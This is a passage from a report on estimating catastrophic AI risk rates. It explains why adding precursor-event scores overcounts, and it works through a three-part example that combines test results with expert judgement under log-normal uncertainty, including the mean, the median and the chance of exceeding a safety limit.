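Adding up nuclear-style scores for these events would give too high a total. Each event with three failures would score 4.8 per cent, the chance that the last barrier fails, and events with one or two failures would score less. The scores add up to about 1.6, nearly 13 times the correct 0.125, because the sum counts each possible catastrophe once for every set of failures that could have preceded it. Wheatley and colleagues warn against a related error, giving Three Mile Island a score of 1 because core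 damage happened, even though a valve might have closed and prevented it. These scores are good for ranking events, but to estimate a rate, an assessor should multiply the number of dangerous actions by the chance that all four barriers fail.

### Combining tests with expert judgement

Most routes to catastrophe have no such counts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step, for example from a model with dangerous biological knowledge to the release of a weapon and mass deaths. The maps are deliberately qualitative. Carlsmith and the superforecasters put numbers on their steps by judgement, without using test results in the calculation. A combined model would use test results where they exist and expert estimates for the rest.

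Suppose a route has three parts. The ranges are invented, and each is meant to contain the true value with 90 per cent probability.

| Part | Source | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | Experts | 1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the barriers | Tests | 1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Chance that such an attempt ends in catastrophe | Experts | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |

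Multiplying the middle values gives one catastrophe in 100,000 years. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a range from one in 100 million years to one in 100 years, but this assumes that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range runs from about one in 5.4 million years to one in 1,900 years. The right range is probably between these two in width, because experts who underestimate attackers in one step may do so in another.

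If better tests narrowed the chance of getting past the barriers to between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the top of the overall range would still be about 780 times the bottom, down from 2,900 times. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from the two expert judgements.

The middle estimate is one in 100,000 a year, and the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is about one in 5,300 a year, or 19 times as high, because the range is so wide that a small chance of a high rate raises the average considerably. Calculating the expected number of deaths requires the mean.

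An assessor should therefore report the rate as a range in powers of ten, label the mean and the median, and list the routes that the estimate covers. If there is a safety limit, the chance of exceeding it is often the most useful number. In this example the limit is one in 10,000 a year and the median estimate is a tenth of that, but there is still a 17 per cent chance that the true rate is above the limit. Waiting four years would not settle what the true rate is, because even at the top of the range the probability of no catastrophe in that time is 99.8 per cent.
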